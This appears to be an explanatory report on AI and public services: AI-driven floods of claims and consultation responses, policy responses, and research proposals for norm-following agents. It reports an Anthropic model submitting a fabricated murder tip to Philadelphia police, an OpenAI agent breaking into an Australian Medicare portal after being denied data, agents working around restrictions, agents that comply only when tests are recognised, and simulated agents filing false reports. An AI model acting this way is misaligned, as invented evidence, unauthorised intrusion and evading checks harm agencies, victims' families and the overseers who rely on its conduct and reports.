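Only 84 cases, from 11 of the countries, met all three conditions. The third excluded the most candidates. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%). In the other 26, only outside sources, such as newspapers and legal journals, blamed AI.

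Requests had become more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42 (50%). In 87% of cases, the cause was how easily a model could write text that sounded legally competent, while a person handled the rest of the process by hand. Courts and legal services had the most cases (19), followed by complaints to regulators (10) and benefits (nine).

### German courts, a go-kart track and the voter rolls

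Germany's social courts hear disputes about benefits, pensions and health insurance. Some reported that their caseload rose by 55% in 2025, which they attributed largely to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long. People now contest refusals that they would once have accepted, but Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants have become more likely to win.

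A rise of this size does the most damage where a court has little spare capacity. For example, a court that can decide 1,000 cases a month and usually receives 950 would receive about 1,470 after a 55% rise, so its backlog would grow by roughly 470 cases a month. After a year, a new claimant would wait almost six months before a judge began on her case. If the court could decide 1,500 cases a month, it would have no backlog.

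Other courts and tribunals have reported similar pressure. Schmitz and colleagues cite research finding that people without lawyers have brought a growing share of cases in American federal courts since 2022, and that their cases have become longer. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* reports that Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, received 40% more cases in 2024–25 than in the year before and named generative AI as one contributing factor.

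RadicalxChange, an organisation that promotes new methods of public consultation, also describes a planning dispute in Sydney. A go-kart track risked losing its lease because others wanted to use its car park, and its operators appealed for support on social media. Supporters used AI to help make 3,682 submissions to the council, almost all in favour of the track. The council's previous record was 800. The operators pointed out that the submissions contained 345,000 words and would take staff 45 days to read.

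These figures give an average of only 94 words per submission, so the council's problem was the number of submissions rather than their length. An ordinary reader could read 345,000 words in about 24 hours. Forty-five working days would be a reasonable estimate only if staff spent about six minutes on each submission, perhaps to record and classify it. AI also explains only part of the volume, because the track had devoted customers and a social media campaign, and some customers would have written without any help.

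In Britain, councils consult residents on local plans, which set out where new homes and businesses may go. Schmitz and colleagues list these consultations among the services that receive more and longer responses. They mention the use of AI tools to sort large numbers of comments into positive and negative.

Most people in the dataset acted in good faith, but some did not. In Brazil, applicants used AI-generated medical certificates to claim disability benefit. In the United States, organised campaigns challenged voter registrations in bulk, asking election officials to check whether other people were entitled to vote. Sending a challenge takes little effort once a model has written it, but officials have to examine each one, and a voter they wrongly remove could lose her vote. These campaigns are closer to deliberate manipulation than to the side effects of many honest requests.

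### Access to rights and distorted opinion

A surge in benefit claims may mean that the benefit is reaching more of the people it was meant for. If 100,000 people qualify for a payment and 60,000 claim it, the other 40,000 are not getting money the legislature decided they should have. An AI agent that helps them apply makes the law more effective, even if the benefits office struggles to cope. Some governments tolerate or deliberately keep complicated forms because the forms hold down the number of claims. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so a rise towards full take-up would cost more than it has planned for.

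Claims with no merit delay everyone else's, but an office can still decide each claim by the same rules as before, however many it receives. That changes if tired staff start to reject letters that look machine-written.

Consultations are easier to distort because officials try to learn something from the submissions as a group. The Sydney council could reasonably conclude that many people wanted to keep the go-kart track, but not that most residents did, because no operator was urging people who preferred another use for the car park to write. Petitions and form letters had the same problem before AI, but officials could recognise a form letter by its identical wording and count a thousand copies as one campaign. A language model can word every letter differently, so that an organised campaign looks like a thousand separate opinions.

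A letter written with AI can contain both useful evidence and padding. A tenant who writes poorly, or in her second language, may describe a real problem with damp far better with a model's help. If officials respond to AI by ignoring fluent letters, they will miss her evidence.

### How much of the surge is due to AI

Schmitz and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the surges, and their method can't show how common flooding is. They have figures on volume for only 25 of the 84 cases. Some of the increases in the 12 services whose figures they plot began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. New laws, economic trouble or a change in eligibility can also raise demand.

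They argue that any other explanation would require many officials and outside observers, in different countries, to have made the same mistake independently. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because they selected cases in which someone had blamed AI. If officials wrongly blamed AI for a change at just 4% of the 2,288 candidate services, the search could have produced about 90 false cases. The officials are also not fully independent of one another, since they read the same news about AI. An agency that wants a larger budget may also have a reason to blame AI for its backlog. The evidence is stronger where the submissions themselves show signs of AI use, as a 4,000-page letter from someone without a lawyer might.

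The dataset could also be missing many cases. Officials notice a long, polished letter, but a short online form filled in by an agent looks just like one filled in by a person. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign that agents were navigating government websites for people, but this may be partly because nobody could have spotted it. Their paper also appeared in August 2026, a month before Meta and OpenAI launched agents that millions of people could use for such tasks.

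Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* reported a warning that public authorities would soon run out of capacity unless they acted quickly. But in the paper itself, Schmitz and colleagues consider acute collapse unlikely, mainly because governments can make it harder to submit a request. They found overworked staff, requests for more money and calls to relax legal duties to respond, but they consider the strain modest compared with earlier mass campaigns of public comments. They think the near-term risk is greatest in services where a successful request is worth a lot of money and complexity has deterred most people, such as courts and tax offices.

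### Fees, identity checks and redesign

Governments explicitly responded to flooding in 56% of the cases, often only with guidance on the use of AI. The table shows how often they used three stronger kinds of response.

| Response | Cases | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, limits and other barriers | 14 (17%) | Japanese authorities blocked some comments on an energy plan by internet address | Shuts out some people with good cases |
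| Redesigning the service | 13 (15%) | South Korea added a way to check whether court case numbers are genuine | Major changes can take years |
| AI tools for staff | 21 (25%) | Brazil uses AI to help detect fake medical certificates | Legal limits, mistakes and dependence on a supplier |

Barriers are the quickest response because they need little new technology. An agency that already takes payments can raise a fee, and one with a website can close a form overnight. With a £5 fee in the council tax example, anyone with less than about a 2.6% chance of success would lose money on average by appealing. That would remove many hopeless appeals, but it might also deter a family with no money to spare and a 10% chance, while a rich household with a 3% chance would hardly notice the cost. A claims firm could pay the fee for its customers and take a larger share of any money they win.

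Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of requests that officials attributed to AI. The fees would apply to journalists and ordinary citizens as well as to people who send requests in bulk. Schmitz and colleagues cite the return of these fees as a response that appears effective, but elsewhere they describe the fees as only under consideration. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether any response worked.

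A barrier aimed at firms may do less harm to ordinary applicants. In the Netherlands, intermediary firms had helped homeowners object to official valuations of their property. The government changed the rules so that these firms could no longer collect fees on certain kinds of request, but homeowners could still object.

Governments could also reduce what people stand to gain, by cutting a benefit or fining those whose claims fail. This works no matter how capable agents become, but the legislature usually has to approve it, and it can defeat the purpose of the benefit.

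Digital identity is a more promising option for many services. It lets people prove online who they are, so an office can, for example, limit each claimant to one open appeal and fill in the details it already holds. More than 100 jurisdictions have such a system. Schmitz and colleagues recommend connecting it to the most exposed services before a surge begins. An identity check would make it much harder for one person to pose as many, but it would not shorten letters or limit the total when many real people each send one. It also suits some services badly, because people who report corruption may need to stay anonymous and homeless applicants may have trouble getting a digital identity.

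An office could go further and replace an open text box with a few precise questions, which would make 4,000-page answers impossible. TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services*, from a Dutch research institute, suggests eliminating some applications by paying benefits automatically to people who qualify. This would help people without an agent as much as those with one. But agencies would have to share accurate records, and a mistake in them could affect how several offices treat the same person, as in the social-scoring scenario. No redesign in the dataset was nearly as ambitious.

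Staff can also use AI to sort and summarise the letters they receive, and governments had introduced tools for this in a quarter of cases. Most of these tools handle one step and leave the decision to a person. They can save staff a great deal of reading, but a summary may leave out an unusual letter that matters, and every office that uses the same model may leave out the same kind of letter.

RadicalxChange wants the US Congress to test software that looks for agreement between groups of people who usually disagree. The trial would run in five to ten volunteer offices and measure the hours saved and the accuracy of the summaries. The software would treat ten thousand letters with the same message as one view, which would discourage campaigns from sending letters in bulk. But a campaign could instead invent people with varied opinions who agree on one point, and language models are good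 at this. The proposal relies on checks of where messages come from to catch it. The number of people who hold a view can also matter. A council that plans to close a bus route needs to know if 3,000 passengers object, even if they all give the same reason.

Congress also faces pressure from its members' own staff, which a fee for citizens would not reduce. RadicalxChange reports that requests to the lawyers who draft bills for the House of Representatives rose by 72% in the first 60 days of the current Congress. The lawyers say they spend longer fixing AI-drafted text from members' staff than they would writing it themselves.

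Schmitz and colleagues fear governments will do little until a surge arrives, then put up barriers because nothing else will be ready in time. The agencies would survive, but people would lose some of the easier access AI had just given them. To avoid this, the researchers recommend that governments check which services are most exposed and find out in advance which responses the law allows.

### A false tip to Philadelphia police

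In 2026, public bodies also had to deal with agents that nobody had asked to contact them. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that during an automated test on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The model filled it in as if it were a witness and claimed to remember someone who matched "the description", though the site contained no description of the killer.

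Anthropic had forbidden its Claude model to log in anywhere, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive. The company acknowledged that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The instructions also left unstated a norm that most people would know without a separate rule, that they shouldn't invent evidence about a murder.

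The tip did little direct damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached an investigator. But nobody knew about it for more than two months. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published its account two days later.

The police called the delay "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. They said technology companies must take all necessary steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. It also said it was changing its training, had briefed the White House and had notified each government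 agency involved.

Anthropic's October report included other cases, such as a model that submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. The company described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of giving up when it can't complete a task. The false tip fits this description poorly, because no rule had blocked the model. Training a model to respect restrictions might therefore prevent many of the other cases without stopping it from lying on a form.

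### The breach of a Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament to reconstruct OpenAI's most serious incident on a public body's systems. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was doing an ordinary research task on medical spending when it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

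OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, other personal information or passwords. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in September, he also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The disclosure took even longer than in Philadelphia, though for a different reason.

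| Incident | Time until the company had recorded it | Further time until it told the agency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 81 days |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 83 days |

OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic to notice what its own model had done, but slower to tell anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed report, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It eventually sent an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read it a day and a half later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard.

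Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In November he called the incident "completely unacceptable" but conceded that its direct implications were minor. The government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) also describes reporting as mandatory under the plans. Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, including one to consider reforming the criminal law, possibly by creating an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent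 harm by an AI model.

That review, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also criticised the government. Officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks but none designed for an agent that broke in during someone else's research project. They were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. The review also predicted more incidents.

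Sometimes nobody can tell whose agent acted on a government website, so the agency doesn't know which developer to ask for an explanation. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI found its agents had used public information from Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, apparently without harm. Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a Department of Education site. It also found suspicious activity on other federal and state sites but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

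### From single incidents to aggregate effects

The Philadelphia and Medicare incidents each involved one agent working on its own task. They show that an agent can burden a public body, or give it false information, even when no user wants anything from that body. A police force that prepared only for people who use AI to write tips would have missed this possibility. Because each incident involved only one agent, they don't show that agents influence one another or that many agents share the same leanings.

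The incidents also can't show how often such events happen. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. If one run in 100 million ended in a break-in, two billion runs would produce about 20. A developer might consider that rate extremely low, but the affected agencies would see a breach every few weeks. The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard companies look. Anthropic's false tip would probably have stayed in a spam folder if the company had not searched its logs, and a developer that never searches will have a cleaner public record.

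Both agents went wrong during a developer's internal runs, so their behaviour is uncertain evidence about products like Muse and Dots. Those products may have better safeguards, but they also handle many more kinds of task, often with access to a user's email and money, and a mistake may be harder to trace if nobody keeps the logs.

Australia's reaction shows how an incident with minor direct effects can still change an institution. The government is creating a regulator because of what the breach suggested about future agents, much as Jedlička would expect. This response could make public bodies safer, but other responses might restrict the public instead. For example, police accept anonymous tips because some witnesses are afraid. If agents sent false tips often enough, a police force might start asking every witness for proof of identity, and someone who had seen a murder might keep quiet.

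## Proposals for agents that read and enforce a community's norms

When Anthropic's model sent Philadelphia police a false tip, its instructions prohibited many things, but not inventing evidence. A rule against doing so might prevent a repeat, but not other mistakes that nobody foresaw. Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who devised the supplier cases that illustrate the boycott model, think no list of rules can solve this problem. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a research agenda published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, they propose agents that find out what a community accepts when they need to act. They also want these agents to help enforce the community's standards by refusing to deal with firms that break them.

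### Why fixed rules are not enough

A human employee also works from incomplete instructions, but fills the gaps by relying on laws and customs. A shop doesn't have to tell the employee who buys its stock not to take bribes. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell point out that laws and customs have gaps too. For example, a rule that firms must pay court judgments promptly doesn't settle whether 30 days is prompt. A court or another classification institution has to decide, and its answer isn't always predictable. The answers also change. American businesses could once turn customers away because of their race, but the law now forbids it.

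The three researchers cite work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that an agent with an incomplete goal may take resources away from whatever the goal leaves out. If a retailer judges its agent only on price and delivery times, the agent may favour suppliers that save money by testing their products less.

This argument mainly supports giving agents a way to resolve cases their guidance doesn't cover. It doesn't show that rules are useless, because a ban on false statements to officials would have covered the Philadelphia case, and whatever replaced fixed rules would also be incomplete.

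### Three rival approaches

In constitutional training, a developer writes down the values it wants a model to have and trains the model on them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between teaching a model clear rules and cultivating its judgment. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was moving from simply listing principles to explaining the reasons for them. A spokesperson argued that a model must understand those reasons to handle situations its developers did not foresee.

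This defence weakens the charge that constitutional training merely encodes fixed rules. But Hadfield (2025) objects in *Alignment is social* that no static document is enough, because societies keep changing their norms. Even a model with excellent judgment can't know that a town changed its norms last month unless it has a way to find out. Another concern is who wrote the document. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits Anthropic with unusual openness but notes that the constitution generally puts the company's interests ahead of those of users and operators.

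In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose agents that take their standards from legislatures and courts instead. These agents would serve their principals loyally but refuse to break the law for them. They note that in 2024 Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, and critics accused the company of imposing its politics. They argue that laws have a better claim to override a user's wishes because elected representatives made them. Laws are also usually clearer than moral principles, people largely agree on where to find them, and courts can settle disputes about their meaning.

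The proposal especially targets government agents, since immunity rules often protect officials from lawsuits after the event. An agent could go beyond a fixed list by looking up current law and, where the law is unclear, predicting how a court would rule. Its prediction would have to leave out improper influences, such as the chance that a judge would take a bribe.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents to do something very close to predicting a court, so their proposal differs less from law-following AI than their criticism of it suggests. The two differ mainly in what the law leaves out. The law usually doesn't require a buyer to drop a supplier that ignores a court order, and some legal limits on governments rarely come before a judge. Laws may also suit agents badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts that are harmless when people do them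 become harmful when AI systems do them at much greater speed or scale.

Strict obedience also causes problems. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report concerns that agents could give rarely enforced rules much more force than legislators intended. Developers would also have to decide whether an agent should follow a law's wording or its purpose. An agent might discriminate while trying to prevent crime. For example, it might refuse a man's request that it would grant to a woman because it had learned that men commit more violent crime.

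The remaining approach is to ask the public how models should behave. Developers have collected people's views and used them in training. Defenders say that public participation can make difficult decisions about AI more legitimate, and *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) sets out milestones for judging how democratic such a process is. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of randomly selected citizens that would choose a small set of model constitutions. Developers would have to adopt one of them to win US federal contracts.

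Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell consider all three approaches worth pursuing. They object that public consultation only lets people answer the questions someone thought to ask, and that developers have often chosen whom to ask. A citizens' council would deal with the second problem, but someone would still have to interpret its constitutions.

### Competence and compliance

The research agenda separates two qualities that are easy to confuse. Normative competence is the ability to predict how a community will judge and sanction an act, and to adjust to it. Normative compliance means keeping to the community's rules even where a breach would go unpunished. The formal account defines both in six steps:

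1. A classification scheme, C, labels each act in each situation as permissible or impermissible.
2. A sanctioning scheme, σ, sets out how each member responds to a violation, for example by complaining or refusing to trade.
3. The two schemes form an equilibrium if everyone acts on them and nobody could do better by behaving differently alone.
4. A new agent doesn't know which equilibrium it has entered. It gives each possibility a probability and updates these probabilities as it sees what people do and punish.
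5. The agent's competence depends on how close its results come to those of an agent that knows the community. If the average shortfall across the communities it might enter is at most ε, the agent is ε-competent, so a smaller ε is better.
6. Its compliance depends on its sanction regret, which is the number of impermissible acts it commits beyond those that occur in the equilibrium. Unpunished acts count too, and later acts count for less.

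Suppose a retailer's agent can buy from a supplier that is appealing a lower court's conviction for not paying its taxes. A strict community considers it wrong to buy from such a firm until the firm wins its appeal, while a lenient community accepts such purchases until the appeal fails. Buying saves the retailer 10 a month. In the strict community, there is an even chance each month that customers will notice and withdraw business worth 30, so buying loses 5 a month on average. The agent initially treats the two communities as equally likely.

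| Agent | Average monthly result if strict | If lenient | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the community | 0 (doesn't buy) | 10 | 5 |
| New, first month | −5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| New, second month | −2.5 | 10 | 3.75 |

The new agent buys in the first month because it expects to gain 2.5. If customers withdraw their business, it knows that the community is strict and stops. If they don't, the probability that the community is strict falls from one-half to one-third, and it buys again. Ignoring the small discount on later results, it earns 6.25 on average over the two months, which is 3.75 less than the 10 earned by the agent that knows whether the community is strict. In the strict community, the new agent commits an average of 1.5 impermissible acts.

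Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell note that if an agent can learn a rule only by breaking it, even the best agent will fall somewhat short. In the example, the agent should pay up to 3.75 for reliable advice before it buys anything.

A competent agent may still break the rules. Suppose it finds that buying through an intermediary cuts the chance of discovery from 50% to 10%. It now gains 7 a month on average in the strict community, so an agent that knew the community and cared only about profit would do the same. The agent is therefore perfectly competent, even though it commits an impermissible act every month. In a true equilibrium nobody could profit this way, so the case assumes the agent has found a trick the community did not anticipate.

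The researchers take their idea of compliance from the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith. Smith thought that a moral person imagines how a fair and well-informed observer would judge her, and tries not to deserve blame even when nobody would blame her.

### Model Specification Institutions

To give agents reliable answers, the research agenda proposes Model Specification Institutions. Each would decide on a community's behalf how agents should behave and keep those decisions up to date. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels, digital juries or oversight boards could deliberate. Democratic procedures, not AI developers, would determine who sits on them, much as the law determines how courts select jurors.

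The institution would produce four things:

- **A model specification document** that states the community's standards in general terms.
- **Datasets of examples** that show what complying with the document looks like.
- **Reward models**, which are programs that score an agent's behaviour against the standards while a developer trains it.
- **A query service** that an agent can ask for a judgment while it works.

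A trade association could run such an institution for members that chose to join. A political community that did not want to leave the matter to individual choice could require agents to follow the law both in their own conduct and in choosing trading partners. Banks already have a similar duty to refuse services to criminals.

Suppose a local official urges a retailer to drop a supplier because of unfair labour practices, and the retailer belongs to a trade association with its own institution. The sources of advice in this example come from the research agenda, but the details are invented:

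1. The agent reads the document, which tells members not to give in to political pressure when choosing suppliers. This would settle the matter if the official's only complaint were that the supplier had opposed his re-election.
2. Unfair labour practices might still be a good reason to drop the supplier, so the agent turns to the examples. They show members dropping suppliers after a tribunal ruling, but not after a mere accusation.
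3. The agent asks a state-run service whether there is a ruling. There is one, but the supplier has appealed.
4. The examples don't cover appeals, so the agent sends the question to the association's query service. Either a human jury decides or a program predicts what a jury would decide.
5. The agent follows the answer and tells the retailer what it will cost.

The fourth step trades some accuracy for speed. A human jury could take days, and an agent with thousands of suppliers can't wait that long each time. A program that predicts the jury's decision would answer at once, and the researchers would regularly compare its predictions with real jury decisions to keep it accurate. But if it disagreed with juries in 2% of cases, a million queries would produce 20,000 wrong answers. Agents with similar questions would also tend to get the same wrong answer until a jury corrected it.

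Some questions about what a community accepts can be answered by checking a list. Organisations such as Thorn maintain registries of known child sexual abuse images, which platforms use to block copies. The registries store a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file, so that a platform can recognise the image without keeping it. The research agenda suggests adapting these registries so that, for example, parents and teachers could control which materials an AI tutor uses. This would work for specific files, but comparing hashes can't show whether an unfamiliar act is acceptable. A registry of disapproved material could also be used for censorship if the wrong people controlled it.

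### Whether agents can learn an unstated rule

Agents would still need some ability to work out a community's norms for themselves, because many norms will never be written down. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield (2026), tested language models for this ability by putting a newcomer into a group of agents with a hidden rule. They believe this is the first such test.

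The newcomer ran on a small model, Gemma-3 4B, and answered difficult exam questions. It could improve its answers by reading the reasoning of two other agents, but they shared it only if the newcomer followed a rule, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the others gave no useful reply and no explanation. The 48 rules were arbitrary so that no model could know them from its training.

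Newcomer agents that had only a record of recent debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a leading model such as Claude Sonnet. They did much better with a normative module, a component that infers the rule and edits the newcomer's answers to fit it. Part of the improvement may have come from telling the agent that there was a rule to find. None of the four kinds of module worked well for every rule and every model.

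The team then gave the other agents personal habits that nobody enforced. Newcomers copied these along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also tended to copy the most habits. In a final test, the newcomer was limited to 200 words, and the habits included writing a sonnet before answering. It would have done better without the habits but usually still copied them. With the strongest model, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. The word limit may explain some of this drop, because some of the rules concerned length. Wynn and colleagues contrast the result with a study of preschool children, who copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a drawback.

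A purchasing agent with this weakness might avoid a supplier just because other buyers happened to use a different one. But the test may understate what agents can do in practice. Real norms often have a purpose that helps people guess them, models already know many of them, and an annoyed customer usually explains what is wrong.

### Agents as enforcers

Human customers now punish norm violators by refusing to deal with them. An agent that only read norms would not replace this punishment, so Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents to treat punishing violations as something the community expects of them.

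O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a narrower version, in which government agents would refuse to deal with any agent not proven to follow the law. This would require far fewer difficult judgments because it would screen agents before a deal instead of judging a firm's past conduct.

### Wrongful blacklisting

Dishonest agents can exploit enforcement by accusing their rivals. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery. Half the agents in each simulation were bad. The researchers had trained some of these on unrelated material, such as harmful medical advice, and instructed others to win at all costs. Any agent could report another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest system a single report removed the accused for the rest of the game.

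In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the agents with the harmful training made many false reports without being taught to. Good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same agents reported mostly real offenders, probably because overfishing hurt them too. But when the bad agents were told to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the fishery's agents within three rounds.

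A small language model that checked each report improved the results in every setting. Removing anyone who made a false report was riskier because it also punished honest mistakes. The most dependable system gave every agent a reputation score and ignored reports from agents with low scores. Each agent started at 2/3. After v accurate and f false reports, the simplest version of the score was

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

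An agent that mixed five accurate reports with five false ones would still score 7/13, or about 0.54. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each new false report count more heavily than the last. If the first counts as three, the second as six and so on, the same agent's score drops to 7/53, or about 0.13. This version was the best or second-best in 11 of the 12 settings.

The best system wrongly removed about half as many good agents as the simplest one while removing the same share of bad agents. This is a considerable improvement, but an honest firm removed by mistake could still lose all its customers. The accused agents had no right of appeal, which real suppliers would need. The agents also received the rules in writing, so the experiment doesn't show how well such a system would handle disagreements about what the rules mean.

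A community could limit the damage by having agents act only on court rulings, remove a firm from the list once it has paid its debt, and refuse fewer deals for smaller offences. In the boycott model, deterrence often doesn't require everyone to refuse.

### Bad norms and captured institutions

The formal account doesn't require a norm to be good. A caste system can be an equilibrium, and an agent that never broke the system's rules would have no sanction regret. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell answer that they want agents to support democratic communities, where the classification institution respects people's equal worth and the people ultimately control it. A national constitution can also overrule a smaller group's norms. In the United States, for example, a religious group may shun members for dressing immodestly but may not physically abuse children.

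This reply helps only where the higher institution is better than the local norm. Democracies have enforced racial segregation by law, and people who broke those laws helped end them. The research agenda leaves some room for such dissent by requiring agents to distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from an accidental breach. But it doesn't explain when an agent should help its principal break a rule in protest, or when other agents should not punish that person. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

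If agents obeyed one institution, lobbies would also have a strong reason to try to control it. A lobby that wants to change a custom today has to persuade many people, but one that controlled a Model Specification Institution could change the behaviour of every agent that consulted the institution by revising a document. A retailers' association, for instance, might revise it to say that paying small suppliers six months late is acceptable.

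Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell rely on democratic selection of members and, for private institutions, on the freedom not to join. That freedom protects retailers better than it protects their suppliers, who may have no say in the association. The boycott model has another safeguard, because people stop enforcing rules that no longer serve them. Agents would preserve this safeguard only if their principals could tell them to stop enforcing.

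Courts could have a similar problem. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single American judge whose ruling changes how every law-following agent interprets a statute. An eccentric or mistaken ruling would then do much more harm than it does now. They suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. This would make it harder for litigants to pick a friendly judge, though a wrong decision by the panel would still affect every agent.

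### Conflicts between communities

The boycott model requires a single shared classification scheme, but most people belong to several communities. A retailer in one country may buy from a supplier in another and sell to customers in a third. The three communities may disagree about cases such as the salesperson who insults a racial group. Courts can decide which rules take priority within a country, but there is often no institution that both sides accept when the conflict is between countries.

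An agent may not notice the conflict. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates with surveys from different societies and finds that the models tend to make societies look more alike than they are. An agent that relied on its training could therefore confidently enforce the wrong community's norms.

Asking a local institution would reduce this risk because the agent would not have to guess. The agent would still have to know which institution to ask, and two institutions might give opposite answers. It seems safer for the agent to tell its principal about such a conflict than to choose a side, although a principal with thousands of suppliers could not settle every conflict.

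### The power of whoever trains the agents

Even a well-designed institution would depend on developers to build agents that consult it and follow its answers. Developers could also decide which institutions counted, or give their own rules priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges the related danger that the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale if it trained models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society. A public institution could take over some of these judgments, but it would need the power to inspect models and check that developers had implemented its decisions.

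Developers may also be unable to train compliance. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) questions whether the threat of sanctions will deter AI agents, whose motives may differ greatly from people's. It describes advantages of agents that accept the law as a reason for action, since they would obey even when nobody could punish them. But *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that alignment training can't instil norms because it selects for conditional compliance.

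In the example of the intermediary, a developer that penalises only the purchases it discovers may teach the agent to hide them better. Sanction regret avoids this problem in theory by counting every violation, but a developer can't count the ones it never finds. It could build test cases with known right answers, but an agent that recognised the tests might behave well only there.

### What exists so far

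By late 2026, researchers had tested a few parts of the programme in simulations, but its central institution was still only a design. In June, Hadfield (2026) listed works in progress that included the Altar Project, on classification institutions for agents that learn by trial and error, and a test of how well language models handle norms that differ between groups and change over time. The list did not include a working Model Specification Institution.

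| Part of the programme | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inferring an unstated rule from other agents' reactions | Tested in simulated debates, with unreliable results |
| Reporting and excluding rule-breakers | Tested in three simulations, with written rules |
| Classification institutions for learning agents | Research under way in the Altar Project |
| Hash registries | In use for illegal images; wider uses are only proposals |
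| Model Specification Institutions | A design |
| Training agents for low sanction regret | A mathematical definition, without a tested method |
| Commercial agents that boycott lawbreakers on a community's behalf | A proposal |

Full-scale enforcement would have to come last, because agents that boycotted firms without a reliable source of judgments would be acting on their own guesses. Checking for a valid court order would be a much easier start, since the agent only has to look up a judgment that a court has already made.

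## Proposals for agent identity, records and market rules

An agent can refuse to deal with a firm that ignores a court order only if it knows which firm it is dealing with. A supplier's agent may appear only as an account name and a series of messages, and its owner can delete it and start another within minutes. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems outside the agents that would make agents identifiable and help people remedy the harm agents cause. They compare these systems to those on roads, where traffic needs number plates, traffic lights and speed cameras as well as trained drivers.

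### Names, certificates and reputations

Identity binding is the counterpart of the number plate. Someone checks who a person or company is and then links that identity to an agent. The other side in a deal doesn't have to see the name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only when needed, for example for a lawsuit.

Each running copy of an agent would also have its own ID, because two people can use the same product in very different ways. If an agent splits a job among helper agents, the ID can link their actions to the original agent. A public registry would let anyone look up an ID and see the information attached to it.

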